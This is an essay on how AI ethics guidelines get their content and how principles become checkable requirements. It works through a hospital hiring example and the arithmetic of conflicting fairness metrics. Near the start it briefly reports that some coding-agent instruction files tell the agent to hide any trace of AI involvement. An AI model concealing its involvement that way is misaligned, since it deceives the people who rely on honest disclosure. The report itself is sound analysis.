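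Demands that apply only to AI also give developers a reason to call their product something else. Héder expects this if well-being becomes the first priority and someone enforces it, because the many inexact definitions of AI leave room for interpretation. A supplier could describe its scan-sorting software as "decision support" or "a scoring formula" to avoid the extra work.

There is already some evidence that people hide their use of AI, though not necessarily to escape extra duties. Among the coding-agent files that Gao and colleagues analysed for transparency, 16% dealt with crediting AI for its contributions. Most of these required disclosure, but some included instructions for the agent to leave no trace of AI involvement.

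A better definition helps only up to a point, because developers can design a product to fall just outside it. Reducing what they gain from avoiding the label is more effective. General rules on safety, privacy and discrimination should apply to all relevant software, which leaves only a few extra duties for AI. Even those can depend on what a product does. If the hospitals require oversight of "any software that changes the order in which doctors see patients", the supplier cannot avoid that oversight by calling its product a scoring formula.

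## Choosing whose judgement supplies the content

The association of 40 hospitals wants to require oversight of any software that changes the order in which doctors see patients. It still has to decide how much oversight is enough, and a radiologist, a patient and a software supplier would probably give different answers. A guideline's content can come from experts, existing law, earlier guidelines, the public or the people who do the work. Each source tends to cause its own problems, and a drafter can learn to recognise the signs.

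### Expert reasoning, with and without public comment

Small groups of specialists write most guidelines. They think about what could go wrong, apply ethical theory and their own experience, and discuss drafts with invited colleagues. Héder calls this the armchair method. Among the seven documents he examined, he found only two exceptions, from the EU and the IEEE, which both asked for public comments.

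The armchair method is quick and cheap. It also lets experts defend a rule that most people would reject, which matters because ethics depends on reasons more than on popularity. But experts with similar backgrounds easily assume that everyone shares their priorities, and nobody in the group corrects them. The mistake becomes clear when outsiders rank the same values differently.

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues made such a comparison in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022). They surveyed a sample of 743 people that matched the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks such as labelling data) and 175 AI practitioners. After they removed inattentive respondents, 516, 607 and 140 remained, respectively. Each person picked the five most important of 12 values, rated values for particular systems (such as one that predicts disease) and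 said which value should take priority when two conflicted.

In the representative sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. When judging a particular system, they also rated the values as less important on average than the public did. So although fairness ranked higher among practitioners, they did not consider it more important than the public did.

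Politics explains some of this gap, but most of it remains unexplained. About 52% of the practitioners called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the representative sample, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this accounts for roughly 27% of the difference over fairness. Women and Black respondents rated most values as more important and were less common among practitioners, which accounts for about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings.

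The practitioner sample is weak because 156 of the 175 answered an open call on Twitter. All the respondents were American, and people who build AI are not always those who write guidelines about it. Still, the result is a good reason for a group of experts not to trust its own ranking.

A mixed committee that takes public comments can correct some of this. *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) describes how the EU's expert group worked. Its 52 members included ethicists, lawyers, machine learning researchers and trade unionists. About half a year into the writing, the group published a draft for comment and also consulted the European AI Alliance, a platform with more than 4,000 participants. The final text appeared in April 2019 and included a checklist, which the European Commission then tested through 50 day-long interviews with companies, two surveys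 and further comments from the Alliance. Most groups ask for comments before they start writing, if at all, so this one had an unusually good chance of finding its mistakes.

Committees are vulnerable to capture because large companies can afford to send people to meetings and answer every consultation. Critics made this charge against the EU group, including one of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. He complained that industry had too much influence, that the group had only four ethicists, and that it had obscured its "red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should be allowed to develop. His profession may explain why he wanted more ethicists, but his point about red lines looks stronger now than it did in 2019. The AI Act has since banned some practices outright, which suggests that prohibitions were politically possible and that the group could have asked for them clearly.

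Comparing drafts can reveal capture. The hospitals could publish a list of every requirement the committee deleted or softened, who objected to it and why the committee made the change. If most of the deletions follow objections from suppliers, the committee needs different members. It also matters who does the testing, because interviews with 50 companies can establish whether companies find a checklist usable, but not whether it protects the people their systems affect.

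### Existing rights and earlier guidelines

A drafter can also begin with human rights law, listing the rights that a system could affect, working out who might lose them and how, and writing a requirement against each risk. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concentrates on three rights: equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, and an effective remedy for people who suffer harm. One of its cases is software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. Here, the right to a remedy means that a prisoner must be able to find out about the profile and contest it.

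Rights have the advantage that states have already agreed to them and courts have spent decades interpreting them. They also protect people who would be outvoted. The EU group based its guidelines on fundamental rights, and an early version of Anthropic's constitution borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

But rights are general. The parliamentary committee found that although many laws may already apply to AI in the UK, the overall legal landscape is "patchy and confused", and that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A guideline that only restates rights has the same gaps. Readers can't use it to work out how many scans a radiologist should re-read each week, or which right takes priority when two conflict.

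Synthesising earlier guidelines takes even fewer resources. The drafter collects existing documents, groups similar demands and keeps the ones that recur, much as Jobin and colleagues reduced 84 documents to 11 principles. This suits drafters who want to use the same words as everyone else. It also keeps a small organisation from overlooking something obvious.

Compiling the most common demands from earlier guidelines repeats their omissions and makes them look like consensus. Hagendorff found hardly any mention of energy use, raw materials or low-paid labour in earlier guidelines, so a drafter who used this method would leave out all three. The omissions can also carry over into surveys. Jakesch and colleagues took most of their 12 values from Jobin and colleagues' review of guidelines, and they acknowledge that they did not ask what other values people wanted. For example, their respondents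 could rank privacy against fairness but could not add democratic control of AI.

An open question can reveal what a synthesis has missed. In May 2026 California invited all its residents to describe how AI affects their work and the economy and what the state should do, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists protecting people and the environment from AI's resource needs among the three themes with the strongest support, although the question was about work and the economy. Data centres were much bigger news in 2026 than in 2019, so the early guideline writers may not have ignored an existing public worry, but anyone who copied their lists in 2026 would have ignored one.

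### Asking the public in a survey

The most famous survey on AI ethics is the Moral Machine, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors to a website chose whom a self-driving car should spare, for instance a child or an elderly person, when it could not avoid killing someone. About 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories showed considerable differences between cultures. A committee could not have established this by discussion, and the researchers hoped that it would inform the debate on AI ethics.

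Héder objects that nobody has shown that these answers are relevant to design decisions. Engineers hardly ever have to choose between two known victims. They decide how fast a car should approach a school, how early it should brake and what it should do when its sensors disagree. A preference for sparing children doesn't settle any of this. Drafters can find useless questions in their own survey before sending it out by asking a developer whether the opposite result would change the design.

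OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey tied much more closely to design. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to the same request and explained their choices. A language model applying OpenAI's Model Spec also ranked the answers, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested by the survey, postponed others and rejected the rest.

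The 80% figure is rough because it depends on how the model interpreted the specification and on which requests OpenAI selected. The company also admits that participants judged answers without weighing trade-offs between principles, and that it never checked with them whether its final proposals matched what they meant. That last check would have taken little effort. The hospitals could show patients the finished rule and ask whether it is what they wanted.

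Surveys should also ask about a particular use of AI. Jakesch and colleagues' respondents put performance ahead of fairness for software that predicts disease or recommends films, but did the reverse for loans and advertising. A question about "AI in general" would average these opposite answers into one that fits neither case. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) adds that this kind of survey reveals little about why people prefer one value to another, so a drafter who gets a surprising result should interview some of the respondents.

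### Letting the public deliberate

In public deliberation, people learn about the subject and consider other people's views before giving their own, whereas in a survey they answer at once. The fullest form of public deliberation is the citizens' assembly. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes how organisers invite people at random, then hold a second draw among those who accept, so that the members match the population in age, gender and social background.

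Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried a lighter online version. Their team, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, let the public write the principles for training a chatbot:

1. They recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never read or talked about generative AI.
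2. Participants voted on statements about how the chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed statements that were duplicate, offensive, irrelevant or unclear, which left 275.
4. Software divided the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes, and scored each statement by its support in both.
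5. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, then merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions.

They call the score group-aware consensus, which is the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 90% of A but only 30% of B support a statement. A simple vote would pass it with 70%, but its score is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, well below the 0.723 it needed. With 86% support in both groups, it would score 0.74 and get in. The larger group therefore can't impose a rule that the smaller one rejects.

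About half the concepts in the public's text also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's text placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in which text they used. Both did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the model trained on the public's text showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Oddly, its answers matched Americans' political opinions slightly less, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its text.

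This is good evidence that ordinary people can supply workable content. But the organisers made many decisions for them. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, and removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. Selecting for consensus also leaves out the disputes that readers most need a guideline to settle. Huang and colleagues did not ask the public what to do when two principles conflict. The process typically produces a list of statements that most people accept, with no order of priority.

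Participants in that experiment voted on each other's statements but did not talk. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum in which a sample of 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents in small groups and questioned experts. Academics and civil society organisations had checked the briefing material for balance. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. Participants were wary of agents that handle medical or financial matters, but became more open to them if the user had to approve the final action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), they also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than guessing from their location or language. A developer could turn that preference into a requirement almost word for word.

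A control group helps show whether such changes of mind come from the discussion or from something else, such as the week's news. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared the views of control groups with those of the 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado who discussed Colorado's AI law in October 2025.

Deliberation most often fails by having no effect. The sponsor chooses the questions and then does what it had already planned. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, recommend that organisers say openly whether they are only consulting people or giving them binding power. They consider consultation legitimate but think it serves a different purpose. A simple sign of failure is that nobody can name a recommendation that the sponsor adopted against its own preference.

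A newer danger is that some participants aren't real people. Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that AI can now fake public opinion, and that the case for exercises like California's no longer holds if the organisers can't trust the input. Processes open to everyone are the most vulnerable. An assembly drawn by lottery is safer because the organisers control who is invited and can meet the participants.

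### Drawing rules from practitioners and testing them on others

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, found that companies increasingly use guidelines and similar tools, but that these often don't fit a particular product or way of working. Rules that come from practitioners should fit better, because people who do a job know where general advice fails.

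Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026), in *What Should I Do?*, tested this in software development. In 2025 they asked Microsoft developers where AI should play the biggest role in their work and what it should not handle. From 860 developers' answers they derived 105 rules for particular tasks, then merged these into 35 guidelines, and 17 outside developers and researchers checked the wording. One guideline prohibits AI from certifying the quality of its own output. Under another, developers should demand that AI ask for clarification when it lacks context.

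The researchers then waited a year to see whether the advice would still hold after rapid changes in AI tools. In August and September 2026, 258 other developers rated the guidelines, 217 at Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub and 41 at the drug company Pfizer. Excluding unsure answers, they rated the guidelines as clear 92% of the time and relevant to their work 91% of the time, and wanted to adopt them 89% of the time. Ratings at Pfizer did not differ significantly from those at Microsoft, though with only 41 people at Pfizer, the study could have detected only a large difference.

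Not all the ratings were high, which makes them more believable. Only 61% wanted to adopt a guideline that limits AI's role in mentoring, and 62% wanted to adopt one on automating routine communication. Choudhuri and colleagues noted that both guidelines fell below 70%, a common threshold for consensus, but kept them because a majority still approved.

Enthusiasts may have raised the averages, because only 8.3% of the invited developers at Microsoft responded, and of five other companies the researchers approached, only Pfizer agreed to take part. Wanting to adopt a rule is also much easier than following it for months, and the researchers did not observe anyone's work. The study is strong evidence that the guidelines are understandable and lasted a year, but weak evidence that they change conduct.

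This method typically fails because practitioners write rules that protect practitioners. None of the 35 guidelines mentions discrimination against the people who use the software, and the only one that mentions fairness is about dividing tasks among the developers. This omission is understandable because the question was about the developers' own work, but it matches what Gao and colleagues found in the instructions for coding agents. A drafter can check for this problem by writing next to each rule whom it protects. If few of the rules on a hospital's list protect patients, radiologists should not have been the only people writing it.

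### Whether the majority should decide

Héder asks whether it is right to put the most popular expectations into practice, or whether protecting minority opinions and values would lead to a fairer society. This question would arise, for example, if a survey found that 90% of patients would accept a chatbot that answers only in English. Jakesch and colleagues likewise caution that although most people in their own study ranked safety above autonomy, this doesn't show that developers ought to do the same.

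Following the majority is sensible when a rule affects everyone in much the same way, as with the layout of a letter to patients. Under the chatbot rule, the 90% who agree lose nothing while the other 10% lose access to advice, so the majority's agreement is a poor reason for the rule.

A representative sample is not enough to protect minorities. It gives each group seats in proportion to its size, so a group with 2% of the population gets two seats out of 100 and can be outvoted every time. Group-aware consensus does better, but only for groups that the software detects, and Huang and colleagues' software found two. If 3% of participants, spread evenly across both groups, reject a statement that everyone else supports, the score falls only from 1 to about 0.94. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is therefore partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule, although the score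 does prevent one large bloc from overruling another.

The drafter should exempt some protections from any vote, and human rights are the obvious candidates. For everything else, it helps to over-represent small groups among the people recruited and to let them meet separately first. Guessing what these groups want is risky. In Jakesch and colleagues' survey, respondents who had experienced discrimination were as undecided as everyone else about whether fairness should come before performance.

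Beltoft and colleagues suggest a way to preserve a minority's view after it has lost. They would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. For a contested provision, the document would include a main version and one or more minority versions, and list who supports each and why. A provision would count as contested only if the disagreement persists after informed discussion, comes from a group and not just from individuals, and concerns values that evidence couldn't settle. They want the same people to draft all the versions, because otherwise the minority's will be worse written. Later readers can then see whether one group keeps losing.

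Beltoft and colleagues designed this approach for the constitutions of national AI models, but it would work for hospitals. A guideline could allow software to help read scans by default, but let hospitals offer a reading without it to patients who object on principle. Staff need to know which version applies to whom, or the contested rule becomes an excuse to do anything. The evidence is also thin, because they have tested their revision process only in a computer simulation, and real committees may behave quite differently. In the simulation, the process remained stable with half the citizens acting in bad faith, provided that three-quarters of the deciding committee acted in good faith.

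### What medicine's methods can contribute

Medical guidelines used to rely on the opinion of senior doctors, much as AI guidelines now rely on the opinion of senior people in their field. Today a panel usually starts with a narrow question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes in patients over 65 better than aspirin does. Researchers search systematically for all the relevant studies. The panel members declare their financial interests, discuss the evidence and often vote anonymously over several rounds, so that a famous professor can't dominate.

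Many panels use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. Certainty has four levels, from very low to high. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low, and the panel then adjusts the rating, for example if the results conflict. The recommendation is either strong or conditional, depending on the certainty of the evidence as well as costs, possible harm and what patients value. Readers can then see how much of the support for a "should" comes from trials and how much from the panel's own judgement.

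A panel writing an AI guideline can follow nearly all of this procedure. It can ask narrow questions, publish its members' interests, hold anonymous rounds and grade its advice. The hospitals could write, "Have a radiologist judge a random sample of scans before seeing the software's ranking. Conditional recommendation, low certainty." From the grade, a small hospital would know that it could reasonably do something else, and researchers would know what to study next.

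Limited evidence makes this approach difficult. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. About 80% had participants from the United States, and only nine had any from Asia. An honest panel would have to label most of its advice as low or very low certainty, and a study of one AI system may be out of date by the time the guideline appears. A panel also can't choose between values by grading evidence. A trial can show how many urgent scans a second reading catches, but not how many hours of a radiologist's time catching them is worth.

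### Matching the method to the goal

No single method suits every goal. The table gives a reasonable main method for each goal and the addition that best makes up for that method's weakness. It omits the goal of improving the publisher's reputation because almost any list of values would serve that goal.

| Goal | Main method | What to add | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help willing readers | Rules from practitioners, tested on others | The people affected, and a check against human rights | Moderate for clear and relevant rules, weak for better conduct |
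| Give a field shared terms | Synthesis of earlier guidelines | Anonymous expert rounds on borderline cases | Weak, since agreement on a word can hide disagreement |
| Supply material for law | Human rights, then a mixed committee with two rounds of comment | A public record of deleted demands | One good case, the EU guidelines, with a publisher close to the legislature |
| Let outsiders criticise the publisher | Public deliberation | Experts who turn the results into specific promises | Moderate that the public can supply content, almost none that publishers then keep their promises |

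The combination in the first row is the most promising for the hospitals. They could begin with the rights that no vote may remove, then ask radiologists, nurses and patients separately what goes wrong with scan-sorting software. A small panel would draft and grade the rules. Staff and patients from hospitals that had not contributed would then rate them, ideally some months later, and the association would publish any remaining disagreement. An association that can make only one addition to the usual expert draft should have outsiders rate the rules, because this can expose unclear wording, missing cases and self-serving rules.

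Each part of this plan has some support, but nobody seems to have tested the whole. The experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison of methods because it changed only the source of the text, but its reader was a language model. A similar experiment with people would give one group of hospitals guidelines written by experts alone, give another group guidelines on the same subject written by the combined method, and compare what their staff did.

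## Turning principles into requirements that can be checked

Whichever method a committee uses, it usually ends up with principles like "AI must treat people fairly". Suppose the association of 40 hospitals adopts this one and then buys software that scores applications for nursing jobs and passes the best ones to a recruiter. Nobody can tell from the principle whether the software is acceptable, and it doesn't help a rejected nurse who wants to complain. Someone has to operationalise the principle, which means turning it into requirements that someone who isn't an ethicist can check.

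### Why drafters stay abstract

Drafters have some good reasons for keeping principles general. A committee can agree on "fairness" more easily than on a specific number, and the same sentence about fairness may have to cover hiring, scans and chatbots. Lundgren thinks it may be impossible to write a checklist that non-experts understand and that suits every context, because a way of handling data that is harmless in a democracy can be dangerous under an oppressive regime. Detailed rules also go out of date sooner. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, warn that a guideline that divides AI development into very small stages becomes unwieldy and may soon be out of date.

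An abstract text leaves the hard decisions to whoever has to apply it. Blanchard and colleagues found this in American military guidance, which includes a question about whether staff have "clearly defined tasks" but gives no criteria for a clear definition. Developers and operators then have to make ethical judgements that they may not have the expertise for. Vagueness also causes problems for outsiders, according to *From Principles to Practice* (2020) by the AI Ethics Impact Group, a mostly German team of researchers. Companies don't know what others expect of them and so worry about red tape, watchdogs can't measure compliance, and legislators don't know what to put into law.

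The review *Challenges of Responsible AI in Practice* gives five reasons why guidelines have so little effect. The first is that they are abstract. The others are that it is hard to choose between values, success is hard to measure, AI work is divided among many teams, and companies lack people who argue for ethics and are accountable for it. Better wording would therefore solve only part of the problem.

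Drafters who want to be specific can start from *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, in which Ryan and Stahl collected the detailed demands of 91 guidelines under 11 principles. Some are easy to check, such as the demand that organisations be able to reproduce their systems' decisions for an audit. Others only look specific. One asks high-stakes fields such as health care to "reconsider" using opaque AI, and a hospital could comply just by thinking about it briefly.

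### What counts as checkable

Munn suspects that operationalising AI ethics is impossible, because someone would have to work each value into the design of a particular product. Lundgren replies that a guideline only has to make clear to a non-ethicist whether the developer has met the requirement, and doesn't need to explain how to build anything. He thinks such a requirement is better than a prescribed technique, which could prevent developers from using a better one later.

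His examples come from a guideline he co-wrote for SHERPA, an EU-funded research project, and cites against Munn. *Guidelines for the Ethical Development of AI and Big Data Systems* (Brey, Lundgren and colleagues) groups over 70 requirements under seven principles. The table applies his standard to shortened versions of five requirements.

| Demand | Can a recruiter tell whether the supplier has met it? |
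|---|---|
| Employees can report unfairness to outsiders anonymously | Yes, by asking for the procedure and trying it |
| There are precise descriptions of who is responsible for privacy and security | Mostly, though readers may disagree about "precise" |
| Developers balance explainability and performance "appropriately"; in recruitment both matter about equally | No, since suppliers of opaque and of simple software could both claim to have done so |
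| The company has a culture that strongly promotes ethical behaviour | No |
| People receive clear and understandable information about what the system can and can't do | Only if someone adds a test |

Lundgren uses the last demand to show that a requirement can leave some room for interpretation and still be checkable by "a reasonable standard", but this is too optimistic. Suppose the supplier sends the hospitals a 30-page manual, and page 22 mentions that the software makes more mistakes with nurses who trained abroad. The supplier will call this clear, but the recruiter will disagree. Courts can apply words like "reasonable" because they have judges and earlier cases to rely on, which most guidelines lack. The hospitals could instead require that, after reading the manual, at least eight of ten recruiters can identify the group of applicants for whom the software is least accurate.

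Lundgren's standard is a good one, even though his own examples don't always meet it. To apply it, a drafter can give two people the same requirement and evidence, and ask each separately whether the supplier has complied. If they disagree, the wording needs more work.

### Two published methods

Brey, Lundgren and colleagues (2019) explain how they wrote their requirements in *Guidelines for the development and use of SIS*, the full report on "smart information systems". They found more than 70 existing guidelines, kept the 25 that suited their purpose, and revised their drafts after three rounds of comments and two workshops. The result has four levels, from general to specific: general values, more concrete conditions, requirements tied to a particular practice, and specific actions.

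They also tie each requirement to one or more of six phases of development, from defining the business aim to putting the system into use. In the first phase, the company compares its aim with the seven principles. If they are compatible, the project goes ahead. If they conflict, the company changes the aim, or ends the project if no change would help. If the answer is unclear, the company proceeds cautiously and keeps watching for conflicts. An employer that wanted software to predict which applicants will become pregnant would have to stop at this phase, before writing any code.

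The guideline also divides "avoid bias" into smaller tasks for different phases. In the first phase, the hospitals' supplier would check whether the hiring criteria favour one sex or ethnic group. Later it would check whether the data cover everyone who might apply and whether cleaning the data has removed a small group. It would then look for assumptions in the model that hold only in one culture. Brey and colleagues admit that developers may not be able to use their text directly. They wrote it for managers and ethics officers, who still have to train the developers and assign the tasks.

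Many requirements in AI ethics guidelines concern procedures. SHERPA's *Guidelines for Ethical Development and Use of SIS* presents a requirement to have a process for reporting harmful bias as an improvement on "AI should be unbiased". Anyone can check whether such a process exists, but a company could have one and ignore every report. The AI Ethics Impact Group warns that relying only on process requirements invites "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with big compliance departments. It recommends combining them with requirements about the system itself.

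The group's own method has four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. For the value of transparency, one criterion is that the developer discloses where the data came from. An indicator is the question "Is the data's origin documented?" The observables are graded answers, from comprehensive records of all training and operating data to no records. The group proposes turning the answers into a label like the energy-efficiency label on refrigerators. HLRS, a computing centre in Stuttgart, describes the label's scale as running from A to G for each value.

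The lower levels don't follow logically from the higher ones. The group illustrates this with a lake that should have good water quality. People who drink the water want little phosphate in it, while people who fish want more, because it feeds the fish. Both accept water quality as the value and phosphate as the measure, but they disagree about how much phosphate is good. A drafter should therefore record who chose each indicator and why, since the choice can favour one group over another.

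### From principle to evidence, step by step

The two methods can be combined into one procedure, shown here for the principle of fairness in the hospitals' screening software.

1. Describe a case that would break the principle. For example, the software rejects a good nurse because she spent three years at home with her children.
2. Find the decision that caused it. The supplier treated gaps in employment as a bad sign.
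3. Write a requirement for the person who makes that decision. The supplier must not use gaps in employment to score applicants, either directly or through a substitute such as total years worked.
4. Choose an indicator, meaning an observable fact that shows whether the supplier has complied. Here it is the change in score when someone adds a three-year gap to an otherwise identical application.
5. Specify the evidence and who keeps it. The hospital stores the scores of 100 such pairs of applications for each version of the software.
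6. Ask how a supplier could pass the test and still break the principle. It might ignore gaps but give extra points for recent training, which parents returning to work often lack. The hospital should then add pairs that test for this.

The same procedure works for other principles.

| Principle | Requirement | Indicator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Give every rejected applicant the two main reasons in ordinary language | How many of 20 rejected applicants can repeat the reasons | Their answers and copies of the letters |
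| Privacy | Delete rejected applications after 12 months | Number of older files still in the system | A dated search of the database |
| Human oversight | Let a named recruiter suspend the software without asking the supplier | Time the recruiter needs to do it in a yearly drill | The record of the drill |

### Testing a heart device against the EU guidelines

In *What a Philosopher Learned at an AI Ethics Evaluation*, the philosopher James Brusseau (2020) describes applying a general guideline to a real product, a device that analyses electrocardiograms for signs of coming heart disease. The manufacturer invited the evaluation but had no member on the team of philosophers, engineers and doctors. Eight to twelve team members usually attended the online meetings.

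The team lost hours by changing its set of principles. For example, a cheap test leads patients to ask for more tests, which takes public money from other uses. The team first discussed this problem under "beneficence", then had to rework the discussion when it adopted a set of principles that covered the problem under "justice". It finally settled on the EU expert group's guidelines.

The team's doctors then started from problems they expected in practice, such as healthy patients whom the device wrongly labels as ill, while the philosophers started from the guidelines. The principle of solidarity led the philosophers to ask whom the training data left out. The data came from a limited area and didn't always record sex or race, so the device might work less well for some patients. When the evaluators used the device themselves, they saw that it showed only green or red, and they began to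 wonder what a patient with a red result was supposed to do. The company later added yellow, though Brusseau doesn't credit the evaluation with the change and wonders whether the new color made matters worse.

The discussions could have gone on indefinitely, so each member used a short form to describe each problem in their own words and match it to one of the guidelines' four broad principles, then to a requirement and a sub-requirement. For example, Brusseau placed the difficulty of knowing who is responsible for an opaque diagnosis under the principle of fairness, the requirement of accountability and the sub-requirement of auditability. The forms were easy to compare, and the team soon agreed on a final list. Brusseau admits that some nuances were lost.

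His account is good evidence that a general guideline can help people find problems, but not that it can resolve them. The team classified the missing data as a matter of solidarity, but couldn't determine from the guideline whether the manufacturer should wait for better data or start selling and collect more. Brusseau thinks the main benefit is that a company faces such questions at all. That may satisfy a company that asked for advice, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the device needs an answer. Outsiders also can't check whether patients benefited, because the manufacturer required confidentiality.

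The hospitals could apply the team's practical lessons to their screening software. They should choose the principles before the evaluation starts, let the evaluators submit applications and read the rejections, and use a short form to reach a conclusion.

### Why software cannot be fair in every sense

Some requirements are perfectly clear and still impossible to meet together. Suppose 2,000 people from each of two groups apply to the hospitals. The share of qualified applicants, p, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. Three demands all sound fair:

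- Among the applicants the software selects, the same share should be qualified in both groups. This share is called the positive predictive value (PPV).
- The software should miss the same share of qualified applicants in both groups. This is the false negative rate (FNR).
- It should select the same share of unqualified applicants in both groups. This is the false positive rate.

These numbers depend on each other. In a group of N applicants, pN are qualified, and the software selects (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For each qualified person it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones. Dividing the number of unqualified people selected by all the unqualified applicants, (1 − p)N, gives:

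False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the software meets the first two demands, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups. The false positive rate is then 1 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 17.5% in group A, but 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 4.4% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 1,000 | 400 |
| Qualified and selected | 700 | 280 |
| Qualified but missed | 300 | 120 |
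| Unqualified applicants | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Unqualified but selected | 175 | 70 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 700 of 875 = 80% | 280 of 350 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 175 of 1,000 = 17.5% | 70 of 1,600 = 4.4% |

An unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The supplier could raise group B's false positive rate to 17.5% by selecting 280 unqualified people instead of 70. But then only half of those selected from group B would be qualified, and recruiters might learn to distrust the whole group. Better programming cannot avoid this conflict, because the three demands are compatible only if both groups have the same share of qualified applicants or the software makes no false selections.

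The AI Ethics Impact Group overlooked a similar problem. To get the best answer to its question about bias in training data, a developer must ensure both "demographic parity", which means selecting the same share of each group, and "equality of odds", which means equal false negative and false positive rates. Suppose group A has a larger share of qualified applicants than group B. Software that selects 70% of qualified and 17.5% of unqualified applicants in both groups satisfies equality of odds, but it might select 44% of group A and only 28% of group B. It can meet both requirements only if it selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it useless. The group calls its tables a work in progress, but the conflict shows why someone should do the arithmetic before a requirement is published.

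The value of p also needs checking. If "qualified" means that past managers gave similar nurses good ratings, and those managers underrated group B, then the figure of 20% partly reflects their prejudice, and all three demands would depend on an inaccurate number.

Since the hospitals can't satisfy every definition of fairness, they can require an open choice between them. Before using the software, and again every year and after each major update, the head of recruitment must:

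1. Define "qualified" for the job, and check that two senior nurses who apply the definition separately to 50 anonymous applications mostly agree.
2. Have nurses assess everyone the software selected and a random sample of 200 rejected applicants from each group, without knowing what the software decided.
3. Report the PPV, the false negative rate and the false positive rate for each group.
4. Choose which of the three must be equal to within ten percentage points, and write down the reasons, the rejected options and who loses by the choice.
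5. Publish the report, and suspend the software if it fails the chosen test.

The second step is essential because employers normally don't find out whether the people they rejected were qualified. It also limits how strict the fourth step can be. Only about 15 of the 200 rejected applicants sampled from group B would be qualified, so if the true false negative rate were 30%, chance alone could easily produce an estimate of 25% or 35%. This sample is therefore too small to check a stricter limit, such as two percentage points.

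For nursing jobs, the hospitals should probably choose equal false negative rates. A qualified nurse whom the software rejects loses a chance at a job, while an unqualified one who gets an interview mainly takes up an hour of the hospital's time. The false positive rate matters much more in criminal justice, where COMPAS harmed defendants by wrongly labelling them high-risk.

### When principles conflict

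Principles can also conflict with each other. The hospitals need to know applicants' ethnicity to test the software for bias, but privacy is a reason not to collect it. Brusseau distinguishes practical tensions, which more money, data or time can resolve, from theoretical ones, which always remain. The hospitals' conflict is partly practical, because an outside body could hold the ethnicity data and give them only the totals. Lundgren adds that some apparent conflicts between privacy and a useful product are really between privacy and a business model, such as selling personalised advertising. A drafter should look for ways to resolve a conflict before giving up part of a principle.

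If a conflict remains, there are four main ways to handle it.

**Ranking** puts one principle above another in advance. The AI Ethics Impact Group suggests starting from the most urgent problem, or favouring values that keep later options open. A hospital can collect ethnicity data next year if it needs them, but it can't undo a leak. Rankings are quick and predictable, but they can give absurd results. A strict ranking of privacy over fairness would forbid even a small, safe collection of data that could reveal serious discrimination.

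**Balancing by context** avoids this by letting the weight of each principle depend on how the AI system is used. Brey and colleagues do this in their rule on explainability and performance. This approach suits varied cases, but people can justify almost any result by calling it balanced. Lundgren instead suggests writing the rule for the most demanding context, for example by giving everyone's data the level of protection that the most vulnerable person needs. This is safer but may be too expensive in less demanding contexts.

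**Fixed limits** rule out some options regardless of what favours them. The AI Ethics Impact Group sorts uses into five classes according to how severe the possible harm is and how much people depend on the decision. Uses in the lowest class need no ethical requirements, and algorithms should not make the decisions in the highest. Screening is less serious for a nurse who can apply to many independent employers than for one who can apply only to the 40 hospitals, which all use the same software. The hospitals might therefore forbid the software from rejecting any application that a human hasn't read. Fixed limits are easy to check, but drafters can foresee only some of the cases that need them.

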